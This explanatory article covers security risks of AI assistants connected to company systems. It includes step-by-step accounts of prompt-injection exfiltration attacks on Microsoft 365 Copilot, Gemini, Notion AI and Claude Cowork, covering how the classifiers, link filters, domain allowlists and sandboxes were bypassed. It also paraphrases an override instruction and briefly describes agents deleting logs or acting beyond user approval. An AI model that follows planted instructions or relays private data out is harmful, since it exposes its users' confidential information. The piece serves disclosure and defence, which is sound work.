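# Data theft, malware and file deletion when AI assistants have access to internal company systems

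## What access an AI assistant gets inside a company, and how data leaves

An AI assistant is a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, connected to a company's data or tools. An assistant that takes several steps on its own is usually called an agent. Staff use assistants to search shared files, summarise email, write software and update customer records. To do this work, an assistant needs much the same access as the employee it works for. In 2025 and 2026, that access led, or could have led, to stolen data, unwanted software and deleted files at several companies.

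Attackers caused some of these incidents, researchers staged others as demonstrations, and a few involved no attacker. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an assistant gets its access, which is mostly ordinary office computing.

### How an assistant reaches company systems

A language model on its own cannot open a file or send an email, so companies run it inside other software that can. Suppose an employee asks when a supplier's contract ends. The software gives the model the question and a list of tools, one of which searches the shared drive. The model produces a tool call, which is a short structured request that names the search tool and the search terms. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then produces either an answer or another tool call. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, describes this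 loop as the design of many agents now in use.

The search results go into the same input as the employee's question. Tools can also do more than retrieve information. The Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre lists sending emails, updating records and running whole workflows among the things assistants do.

A connector is software that links an assistant to a data source, such as a mailbox or a database. Developers used to write a separate connector for each source. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released an open standard for connectors, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer sets up a program called an MCP server for a system, and any AI application that follows the standard can then connect to the server and use the tools it offers. At launch, Anthropic provided ready-made servers for Google Drive,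 the chat service Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub and the database Postgres.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in the directory for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. An administrator can now authorise a connector once for a whole organisation, and staff find it already working when they first log in. An employee's assistant may therefore be connected to company systems without the employee having chosen to connect it. According to Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), one deployment may involve several clients and servers, separate services that grant permission, and databases or outside products behind those.

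With *delegated* permissions, an AI assistant acts as the employee who is using it. With *application* permissions, it has its own account and can reach whatever administrators granted to that account, regardless of who is using it. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 (Microsoft's email, calendar, file-storage and chat services) uses delegated permissions. Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector* explains that the assistant can reach only items the employee could already open, and only the kinds of data the company approved for the connector. Its access is therefore narrower than suggested by the connector's list of permissions, which Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) called "terribly extensive" at first glance.

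In May 2026, Microsoft tested that second limit on its own Copilot and three rivals, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. None of them opened a file that the user had no right to see. Microsoft published the tests to argue for Copilot over its rivals, so a result in their favor is fairly believable. In one partial exception, on a site restricted to certain groups, Claude told a user outside those groups that a file existed and gave a rough summary drawn from search data. That finding suits Microsoft, so it deserves a little more caution.

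An assistant can sign in as an employee or under its own identity, and neither is clearly safer. An assistant that signs in as the employee has only the employee's access, but the logs record its actions under the employee's name. Emails that Claude sends through the connector are marked as an agent's work, but file changes, calendar changes and chat messages are not. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving every agent its own identity and keys. This makes the logs clearer, but administrators may give the agent's account too many permissions. The guidance gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

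The assistant never receives the employee's password. Under OAuth, the common standard for this, the employee signs in with Microsoft, which issues the connector an access token, a string of characters that lets software use the account. According to Anthropic, the access tokens for its Microsoft 365 connector last 60 to 90 minutes. A second, longer-lived token then obtains new ones, and by default it expires only after 90 days without use. An employee can therefore sign in once, confirm it on a phone, and leave the assistant signed in for months. Someone who steals a working token may need neither the password nor the phone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers obtain tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or store them badly.

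The Microsoft 365 connector is read-only by default. An administrator can switch on about 35 more tools that send email, post chat messages, create inbox rules, and replace, move or delete files. In its normal mode, Claude asks the user to confirm before it sends a message or changes a calendar. Deleting a file is not among the actions that need this confirmation, although an administrator can require approval for it. In "Automatically approve" mode, Claude asks the user only about actions that an automated check flags as risky enough. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

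### Where the comparison with a trusted employee fails

An AI assistant inside a company has the same access to files, a mailbox and tools as a trusted member of staff, but comparing the two is a poor way to judge the risk.

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department has permission to read 50,000 files on the company's shared drives and opens 30 a week. At that rate, she would need about 32 years to open them all. The files she has never opened include a salary spreadsheet that somebody shared with "everyone" in 2019 and the draft terms of a merger. Her permissions allow her to read both, but she has had no reason to look for them. Once she connects an assistant, every question she asks can trigger a search of all 50,000 files, and the best matches go into the model's input whether or not she knew they existed. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector does not let a company limit that search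 to chosen sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's shared file store.

Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes Copilot as a search engine for everything staff can technically access, and blames years of neglected permissions. Microsoft likewise tells customers to allow "just enough access", its phrase for least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access the job needs. This is fair, since the assistant created no new permissions. But loose permissions did limited damage when exploiting them took years of reading, which the assistant makes unnecessary.

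An agent's speed can also make data theft harder to catch. A dishonest employee needs time to copy thousands of documents, and a colleague may notice, whereas an agent can make dozens of tool calls while its user is away for a few minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them.

Withdrawing access can also take longer than it does with a person. Some connectors query the company's files live, while others copy the files into the AI vendor's own store and search the copy. Microsoft points out that a change in permissions may not take effect in the copy until the next synchronisation, so an employee who loses access to a folder in the morning might still get answers from it that afternoon.

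The biggest difference between the assistant and an employee, though, is that a language model cannot reliably tell who wrote an instruction and whether that person has the authority to give it. A purchasing clerk who reads "pay this today" in a supplier's letter knows that the supplier wrote it and that the supplier is not her manager.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *indirect* when the attacker plants the text in an email, document or web page that the model will read later. A harmless example comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025:

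1. A recruiter's software gives a model an instruction: score whether this CV meets our requirements.
2. The software adds the text of a candidate's CV underneath.
3. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV, for instance in white letters on a white page, that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview.
4. The model receives the recruiter's instruction, the CV and the hidden line as one run of text, and it may well produce an approval.

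The candidate did not break into anything and had no access to the recruiter's system. Sending in a CV was enough.

Prompt injection does not always work. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term in 2022, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models do not respond identically on every run, but that there is a "very good chance" a model will obey an instruction it finds in a web page. Developers can lower the odds by telling the model to ignore such instructions, but attackers can rephrase them in endless ways.

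The underlying problem is that language models have no internal separation between commands and data. A model takes the text so far and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one (unrelated to access tokens). David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers learned to stop it because database software can keep commands and data separate and never run the data. Developers of language models can label untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, and both help, but David C expects that nobody may ever fix the problem completely.

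People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the AI vendor that doesn't concern them.

A user may not notice when an AI agent leaks private data. In an experiment by Lan and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of a web page, and the software automatically loaded the page's title and description, where the researchers had hidden an instruction. The agent sent private data to an outside server and could then return an ordinary summary. The researchers used a small model on their own machines and placed the private data directly in its input, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on current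 commercial products.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a similar problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into runnable software, kept usage statistics in its own folder, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records with its notes.

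The compiler acted on two sets of rights, its own and the user's, and had no way to keep them apart. A program tricked into misusing its own authority in this way has since been called a "confused deputy". Hardy could not find a bug in the code, which was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra right. Similarly, an assistant that summarises incoming email is harmless until an administrator adds a tool for sending email.

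The six agencies give a modern version, also hypothetical. In it, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent relies on, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account did everything.

Hardy's remedy was to give the program a specific permission with each file, so that it could write debugging output only where the user was allowed to write. This is hard to apply fully to AI agents. Hardy's compiler had no way to specify which of two parties it was acting for at a given moment. With an agent, according to Lan and colleagues, it is unclear what the user wanted in the first place, because the request and the planted text arrive together. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises companies to design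 systems on the assumption that somebody will confuse them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

### The lethal trifecta, and the ways out

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together put an assistant at risk of data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker plants instructions in the untrusted content, and the assistant follows them to retrieve the private data and send it out.

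A company can easily, by accident, give an assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A mailbox supplies the first two, since it holds confidential messages and anyone can write to it. Permission to send email supplies the third. GitHub's official MCP server provided all three on its own, because it could read public comments written by strangers, read a company's private code, and publish changes where those strangers could see them. More often the parts come from different suppliers. An employee might connect a file store and, days later, a web-browsing tool, and neither supplier would be in a position to notice the combination. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging this kind of mixing.

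An assistant can leak data just by requesting a web address, because the address can carry extra text and the server that receives the request can record it. If an assistant loads a picture from an attacker's server, and the picture's address contains a line from a contract, that line has left the company. A link can do the same once the user clicks it. Security specialists call this data exfiltration, which means moving data out of an organisation, or to people not entitled to it, without permission. The term does not cover data that an approved assistant sends to its vendor for processing, although, as Microsoft points out, that data has also left the company's systems and administrators have less control over it.

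By June 2025, Willison could list more than a dozen products in which people had found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. EchoLeak, disclosed that same month, was a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data. Willison (2025) attributed it to the same three ingredients in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The vendors fixed almost all of these products quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That stops the theft, but the model will still follow planted instructions, some of which do damage without sending any data outside the company.

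### Three harms and three origins

An assistant's access can lead to data theft, the installation of malware (software that works against the computer's owner), and the deletion of files or records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe hypothetical cases of the last two. In one, instructions in a phishing email lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In another, a company gives an agent wide rights so that it can install security updates, and an insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes records that would have helped investigators, because its permissions allow it to.

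Any of these harms can begin in three ways. An attacker may plant text for the assistant to read. An attacker may steal credentials, such as an access token, and use the connected systems directly, so the model's judgement plays no part. The assistant may also make a mistake without any attacker being involved. In August 2026, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* described a low-stakes case in which an assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list to do it. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

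The origins can also run together. Planted text might induce an assistant to reveal a token, which the attacker then uses without the assistant. What has to be in place differs from case to case:

| | Planted text | Stolen credentials | The assistant's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data theft or exposure** | Private data, untrusted content and a way out (the full trifecta) | A token that can read the data | Private data, and somewhere to put it where the wrong people can see it |
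| **Malware installation** | Untrusted content, and the ability to download or run software | A token that can install or publish software | The ability to install software, and a bad choice of what to install |
| **Deletion** | Untrusted content, and the ability to delete | A token that can delete | The ability to delete |

Of the nine boxes, only theft by planted text needs all three parts of Willison's trifecta, which are private data, untrusted content and an outside channel. A company that applies his test, finds that its assistants can't send data out and stops there has dealt with little beyond that kind of theft. Deletion needs the least, since it can happen without private data or an outside channel, and without untrusted content when the cause is the assistant's own mistake. Hardy's compiler destroyed Tymshare's billing data without sending anything to anyone.

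How much harm a deletion does depends mostly on the system that holds the data. When Claude deletes a file through the Microsoft 365 connector, the file goes to the recycle bin, and someone can restore it. When an agent sends a delete command directly to a database, there may be no recycle bin to restore the data from.

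## Microsoft 365 Copilot: confidential files sent out after one email

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had added Microsoft 365 Copilot to their office software by mid-2024. In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, disclosed an attack on Copilot, also called EchoLeak, that required only one email. The employee who received the email did not have to open it.

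A zero-click attack needs no mistake by the victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported at the time that Aim Labs had described EchoLeak as the first such attack found in an AI product. Over the next 18 months, researchers found several more ways to get data out of the same assistant. These were demonstrations rather than thefts, but they form an unusually long public record of Microsoft patching a single product against one kind of attack.

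Microsoft has given the name Copilot to more than 80 products, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, and this makes reports of attacks harder to follow. EchoLeak affected the business assistant, while one of the later attacks worked only on the free consumer version.

### One email, step by step

Reddy and Gujral, two researchers at George Washington University, pieced EchoLeak together from what Aim Labs and others had published. They did not reproduce the attack, and Microsoft's filters are proprietary, so their explanation of why each filter failed is partly inference. The sequence itself is clear:

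1. The attacker emails an employee of the target company. The message is plain text with no attachment, so an ordinary spam or virus filter has little to catch.
2. The email sits in the mailbox. Nothing happens yet.
3. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about, say, the progress of a project. If the attacker's email is among the best matches in Copilot's search, it goes into the model's input next to the company's own documents.
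4. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive details in its input, writes them into the web address of an image, and includes that image in its answer.
5. The program that displays the answer requests the image, and the details reach the attacker's server with the request.

The employee gets an answer that contains what looks like a broken picture. The email also includes an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer shows where the picture came from.

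The attacker needs to know very little about the company, because an email can ask for whatever is most sensitive in the model's input and Copilot finds and selects it. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company gets a large language model (LLM) to use data that the sender has no right to see. This is prompt injection with all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta in place. Copilot could not send email on its own, but its ability to display pictures provided the third part, a way to get the data out.

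The attacker could not choose when the data was sent, because the attack worked only once the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. The amount of data was also limited, because a web address can in practice hold a few thousand characters at most. The address of one picture can carry a password or the key terms of a deal, but hardly a long contract.

### Three defences that did not hold

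Microsoft had expected attacks like EchoLeak. Copilot had three protections that should each have stopped it, but Aim Labs found a way past all of them.

The first was a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, here ordinary content and attempted prompt injection. Microsoft called it XPIA, for "cross-prompt injection attempt". An email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions and send data to some address would have triggered it. Aim Labs instead wrote the email as if to the human recipient, in the tone of a routine office request about compliance. Offices send many emails asking people to gather documents. A classifier strict enough to stop them all would also stop much of the company's mail, so an attacker who writes blandly enough has a good chance of getting through.

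The second protection removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which has two ways to write a link. The address can come directly after the words that the user clicks, or those words can carry a label, with the address next to the same label further down. Microsoft's filter removed links written the first way but not the second. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot's defences gave way under "modest adversarial pressure", which is a fair description of this filter because the second way is a standard part of Markdown.

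After bypassing those two protections, Aim Labs could put a link in Copilot's answer, but an employee would have had to click it. Images needed no click because the program showing the answer loads them automatically.

The third protection was a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which domains a web page may load things from. The attacker's domain was not on Microsoft's list, so the browser refused to load the picture. But the list did include Microsoft's own domains, among them one for Teams, its chat and meeting service. Teams had a preview function that would fetch any web address it received. Aim Labs therefore pointed the picture's address to Teams and put the attacker's address inside it. The browser allowed the request because it went to a Microsoft domain, and Teams then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen details.

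The list of domains worked as Microsoft had designed it, but the design wrongly assumed that a request to a permitted domain would go no further. The same assumption failed again in 2026, with a different Microsoft service.

### Microsoft's response to EchoLeak

Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft that month. Microsoft did some initial work on it in April and completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for severity.

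Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also reported Microsoft's statement that attackers had not obtained sensitive user data. Microsoft is in a good position to know because it runs both Copilot and the Teams service that forwarded the request, but outsiders can't easily check the statement because no other party has that access.

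Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in commercial use. There was no real victim, although that wording suggests one. But Willison called it an "extended variant" of known attacks. According to Embrace The Red, the use of pictures to get data out of a chatbot goes back to Bing Chat, Microsoft's earlier AI search assistant. Aim Labs' contribution was to show that the technique worked on a company's confidential files, through an email that nobody had opened, and despite the protections Microsoft had built to stop it.

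### SearchLeak: one click and a race

In June 2026 Varonis, a company that sells data-security products, described a second way to attack the business version of Copilot. This attack, SearchLeak, began with a link instead of an email. Copilot has a page for searching company data, and the page's web address can include a search query, as the address of a Google results page does. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) found that Copilot treated this query as an instruction and carried it out as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore write a full set of instructions into a link and send it to an employee by any channel.

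The employee had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, which is what staff learn to look for when they check whether a link is safe. Tools that block suspicious links were also unlikely to block it.

Once the page opened, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's defence was to wrap Copilot's finished answer in a block that made the browser show any image code as text. But Copilot's answers appear on the screen bit by bit as the model produces them, and Microsoft applied the wrapping only at the end. By then, the browser had already treated the code as an image and requested it, which sent the data out. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two things happens first.

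Varonis still had to get past the list of permitted domains, and it did so much as Aim Labs had a year earlier, using Bing instead of Teams. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was a permitted domain. It can search for pictures similar to one on the web, which requires it to fetch that picture from whatever address it receives.

In the demonstration, Copilot sent out the subject line of an email. Services often put login codes in subject lines, and an attacker who already has somebody's password may need only the code. Varonis says the same method could reach calendars, meeting notes and any file the employee could open. The company, which sells protection against flaws like SearchLeak, predicts that they "will become the backbone of enterprise attacks". Taler mentions no victims.

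Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and had fixed it by the time Varonis published on 15 June. Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical", the highest grade in its system. The CVSS scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, as The Hacker News reported in *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

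### CoSnitch and the consumer version

Varonis published another one-click attack, CoSnitch, on 18 August 2026. It worked on Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, not on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and took data from the Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar accounts that a user had connected. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says in its opening that the attack takes data "from enterprises". That could be true if an employee connects a work account to the personal assistant, but companies that use only the business version were not exposed to this flaw.

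The first step was similar to SearchLeak's. A link contained a prompt, and an additional, undocumented setting in the address made Copilot run the prompt when the page loaded. Varonis had already used the basic method in Reprompt, an earlier attack on Copilot Personal, and was surprised that it also worked on the business product, where it had expected stronger safeguards.

CoSnitch could also affect later conversations, because Copilot Personal remembers facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text on the page could add an attacker's instructions to that memory. According to the United Nations University (UNU), these instructions remained after the user changed their password and moved to another device, and the only reliable fix was for the user to check the memory settings by hand. Few people would think to do that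 after a security incident, since the standard advice is to change the password.

Varonis reported the CoSnitch flaw (CVE-2026-24301, severity score 8.8) in December 2025. Microsoft released a fix about eight months later, on the day the flaw was made public. Breached.Company found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Varonis says it found the flaw largely by asking Copilot about itself. In ordinary use, Copilot's answers revealed enough about how it worked that the researchers did not have to reverse-engineer the software.

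### ReLeak: three more exits

By then other researchers were also working on the business version. On 6 August, Rubrik, which sells backup and security software, published an attack named ChatMate. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how an attacker gains a live channel into the conversation when an employee asks Copilot about a malicious document. An attacker using EchoLeak had to put every instruction into one email, but with ChatMate the attacker could send a request, read Copilot's reply and decide what to ask for next.

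Cato AI Labs, which discovered EchoLeak when it was called Aim Labs, also returned to Copilot that summer. It had taken its new name after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three zero-click attacks.

All three began as EchoLeak had. The attacker sent an email, the employee asked Copilot an unrelated question, and Copilot retrieved the email and followed it. They differed in how the data got out:

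- **An image address.** Copilot put the data into the address of a picture, the browser loaded it automatically, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel, but had needed a click.
- **A link in a saved file.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. The planted email had Copilot put a link containing the data into such a file. Microsoft's servers then processed the new file in the background and requested the link. In Cato's tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file.
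- **Running code.** Copilot can write and run short programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic goes in or out. Cato got past the seal and had a program send the data directly to an outside server.

The saved file is perhaps the most troubling of these. An employee who noticed something odd in Copilot's answer and immediately closed the window would not have prevented the theft. A list of permitted domains in the browser would not have prevented it either, because the theft did not involve a browser.

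Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code-execution flaw on 17 September, the saved-file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato reported it. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft made the changes on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Cato said it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks, though researchers outside Microsoft have only a limited view of what happens in customers' accounts.

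| Attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot | Where the instructions were | How the data left | Microsoft service that sent it out | Fixed | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EchoLeak** | Email | Image address | Teams | May 2025 | 9.3 |
| **SearchLeak** | Web link | Image address | Bing | By 15 June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 |
| **ReLeak, code execution** | Email | Program run by Copilot | Copilot's sandbox | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |
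| **ReLeak, saved file** | Email | Link in a new document | OneDrive and SharePoint | 11 November 2026 | None confirmed |
| **ReLeak, image** | Email | Image address | Bing | 15 November 2026 | None confirmed |

In every row, the machine that finally contacted the attacker belonged to Microsoft, so a firewall at the victim's company would have recorded only normal traffic to Microsoft. Because of this, customers could do little about these flaws, and Microsoft could fix them for everyone at once.

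The CVSS scores are a poor guide to which attack a company should worry about most. Microsoft first gave the code-execution flaw 7.4 and later raised it to 8.6. Changing the answer to one question, whether the victim has to take part in the attack, can make exactly that difference. The same answer accounts for the gap between SearchLeak's two scores, 6.5 and 7.5, so Microsoft and the database need not have disagreed about anything else. In SearchLeak the victim clicks a link, which surely counts as taking part. In ReLeak the victim asks Copilot a normal work question, which is hard to classify because CVSS predates this kind of software.

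### Whether the patches fix the cause

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in making that criticism. The flaws are not in doubt, since Microsoft patched all three.

The patches did not remove the cause. Both EchoLeak and ReLeak start when Copilot treats a stranger's text as part of its task. More than a year after the EchoLeak fix, Microsoft's injection protections failed to block any of the three ReLeak attacks.

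Even the routes did not all stay closed. After EchoLeak, Microsoft had reason to check every permitted service that would fetch an address on request. Bing was one of these services, and Varonis used it in SearchLeak. That gave Microsoft reason to examine Bing in particular, yet Cato reported a similar relay through Bing within about ten weeks of Varonis's publication. In its SearchLeak report, Varonis gives security teams the good advice to review their lists of permitted domains for this problem, but only Microsoft can do that for Copilot's own pages.

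There is a reasonable case for what Microsoft has been doing. If nobody can fully stop prompt injection, as David C suspects, a vendor should concentrate on blocking the routes by which data can leave. Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion. Of the defences they compare, they expect strict limits on where a page can send requests to stop a zero-click theft, and labelling untrusted text to fail if a company relies on it alone. They present some of this comparison as test results but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so it is best read as informed opinion.

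It is hard to block every route by which data can leave Copilot because Microsoft keeps adding features that create new ones. Two of the three ReLeak attacks relied on Copilot's ability to create files and to run code, both of which customers want from an assistant. Neither feature looks like a way to send data out. The background processing of saved files is the kind of service that one team builds for a harmless purpose and the team working on Copilot may never hear about.

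A more fundamental remedy is possible: Copilot could leave emails from unknown outsiders out of its input whenever the question concerns the company's internal affairs. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak then "fails by design", whatever the email contains and whatever ways of sending data out remain open. They mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced options to restrict the use of outside messages in some situations. Leaving these emails out makes the assistant less useful, because a sales manager who asks whether a new customer's order fits the company's discount rules needs an answer that draws on both the customer's email and the internal rules. The remedy also would not have stopped SearchLeak, whose instructions came in through a link.

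The number of published Copilot flaws rose between 2025 and 2026 partly because more people were looking and had better tools. The increase doesn't mean that Copilot became less safe. Cato, for example, used AI agents to find the weak points in ReLeak. Under the researchers' direction, the agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can use agents in the same way, so it is risky to count on a new way of getting data out staying undiscovered for long.

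### The same theft from other assistants

In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed a very similar flaw, called GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching company data. The attacker planted instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, the assistant retrieved the instructions, gathered confidential data and put it into the address of an image. The employee did not have to click on anything. Google responded by changing how the product retrieves and handles company data, which is a broader fix than blocking one address.

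In January 2026 another security company, PromptArmor, demonstrated thefts from two more assistants. One was Notion AI, part of the note-taking and document service Notion. A user uploaded a CV with hidden text in it and asked the assistant to update a list of job candidates. The assistant added an image to the page and put the contents of the list in the image's web address. Notion asks users to approve such edits, but the browser loaded the image before the user answered.

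The other was Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. PromptArmor hid instructions in a document that a user might plausibly download and give to the agent. Cowork runs its commands in a sandbox that blocks most outside addresses but has to allow Anthropic's own. Following the hidden instructions, the agent uploaded the user's files to Anthropic with an access key for the attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them. Uploads don't have the length limits of image addresses, so the attacker could take whole files.

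## Vercel: internal systems entered through an employee's AI tool

On 19 April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, disclosed a break-in through an employee's AI assistant. The assistant's maker held a token for the employee's Google account, and the attacker stole the token and used it directly. The attacker did not need a model to follow planted text, unlike in the attacks that researchers staged on Copilot, Gemini, Notion and Cowork.

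The assistant was Context AI Office Suite, from a small company called Context.ai. Vercel had never bought it.

### From a game cheat to customers' passwords

Context.ai released the Office Suite in June 2025 as a consumer product open to anyone. Its agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other applications if they had access tokens for them. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted what Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) calls "Allow All" permissions. Neither company has said when this happened.

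In February 2026, malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Lumma is an infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords and login sessions and sends them to criminals. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that the employee had been downloading cheats for the online game Roblox, a common source of Lumma infections. The stolen logins were for Google Workspace (Google's email, calendar and file service for companies) and several developer services.

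In March an attacker got into Context.ai's servers on Amazon's cloud. Context.ai noticed, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, warned the one customer it believed was affected and shut down its consumer product. It learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also taken users' tokens.

One of those tokens gave access to the Vercel employee's Google account. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), which the company updated throughout the investigation, the attacker took over that account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into an internal environment. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are stored settings that often include passwords and keys.

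Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests that the attacker may have used a shared company login, found credentials in email or files, or gone through another connected tool. The attacker could also have used password-reset links sent to the mailbox.

The malware is the least certain part of this account. Hudson Rock, which sells data about infostealer infections, called this one the "likely" origin because it had no other infection on record for Context.ai. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Hudson Rock, the news site CyberScoop and Context.ai. But CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* relied on Hudson Rock for this claim, and Context.ai's statement does not mention malware, so Hudson Rock is the only source. The explanation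 is still an inference, though a good one, because the timing and the stolen logins fit it.

Hudson Rock also found that the infected employee managed Context.ai's projects on Vercel's platform, and it suggests that this access helped the attacker get into Vercel. That seems doubtful, because a Vercel customer like Context.ai can normally reach only its own projects, and both Vercel and Context.ai say the attacker got in through the stolen Google token.

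### Two months, not 22

Some accounts place the start of the breach almost two years earlier. That date comes from the first version of Trend Micro's analysis, which the company corrected a day later.

| Event | Trend Micro, 20 April | Trend Micro, 21 April |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker compromises Context.ai | June 2024 | February 2026 |
| Attacker enters the employee's Google account | Late 2024 to early 2025 | March 2026 |
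| Attacker begins listing customers' variables | Early to mid-2025 | March to April 2026 |
| Time from the start to Vercel's disclosure | About 22 months | About two months |

The later dates are right. Context.ai did not release the Office Suite until June 2025, so nobody could have stolen a token from one of its users in June 2024. Context.ai also dates the break-in on its servers to March 2026. Trend Micro had labelled the 2024 date "confirmed" and attributed it to Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, but Vercel's bulletin gives no start date. In the correction, Trend Micro also withdrew its statement that the attack had exposed customers' secrets across the whole platform.

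The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* dates the infection to 17 February, 61 days before the disclosure. The attacker spent the first part of that time at Context.ai, so the intrusion into Vercel itself was shorter, but its exact length is not public.

### Why one employee's consent was enough

When a person connects an outside app to a Google account, Google shows a consent screen listing the permissions, called scopes, that the app requests. A scope might let the app read a calendar or, in an example from the security company Averlon, "See, edit, create, and delete all of your Google Drive files". If the person agrees, Google issues the app a token for those scopes.

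An employee can give an outside app access to their Google Workspace data without anyone else's approval, unless an administrator has required it. According to Google's instructions for Workspace administrators, staff can by default sign in to any outside app, and the app can request any of that person's data that the company has not restricted. Context.ai needed no contract with Vercel because an employee granted the app access. Context.ai said Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" this. Vercel has not published those settings, but they evidently did not block the grant.

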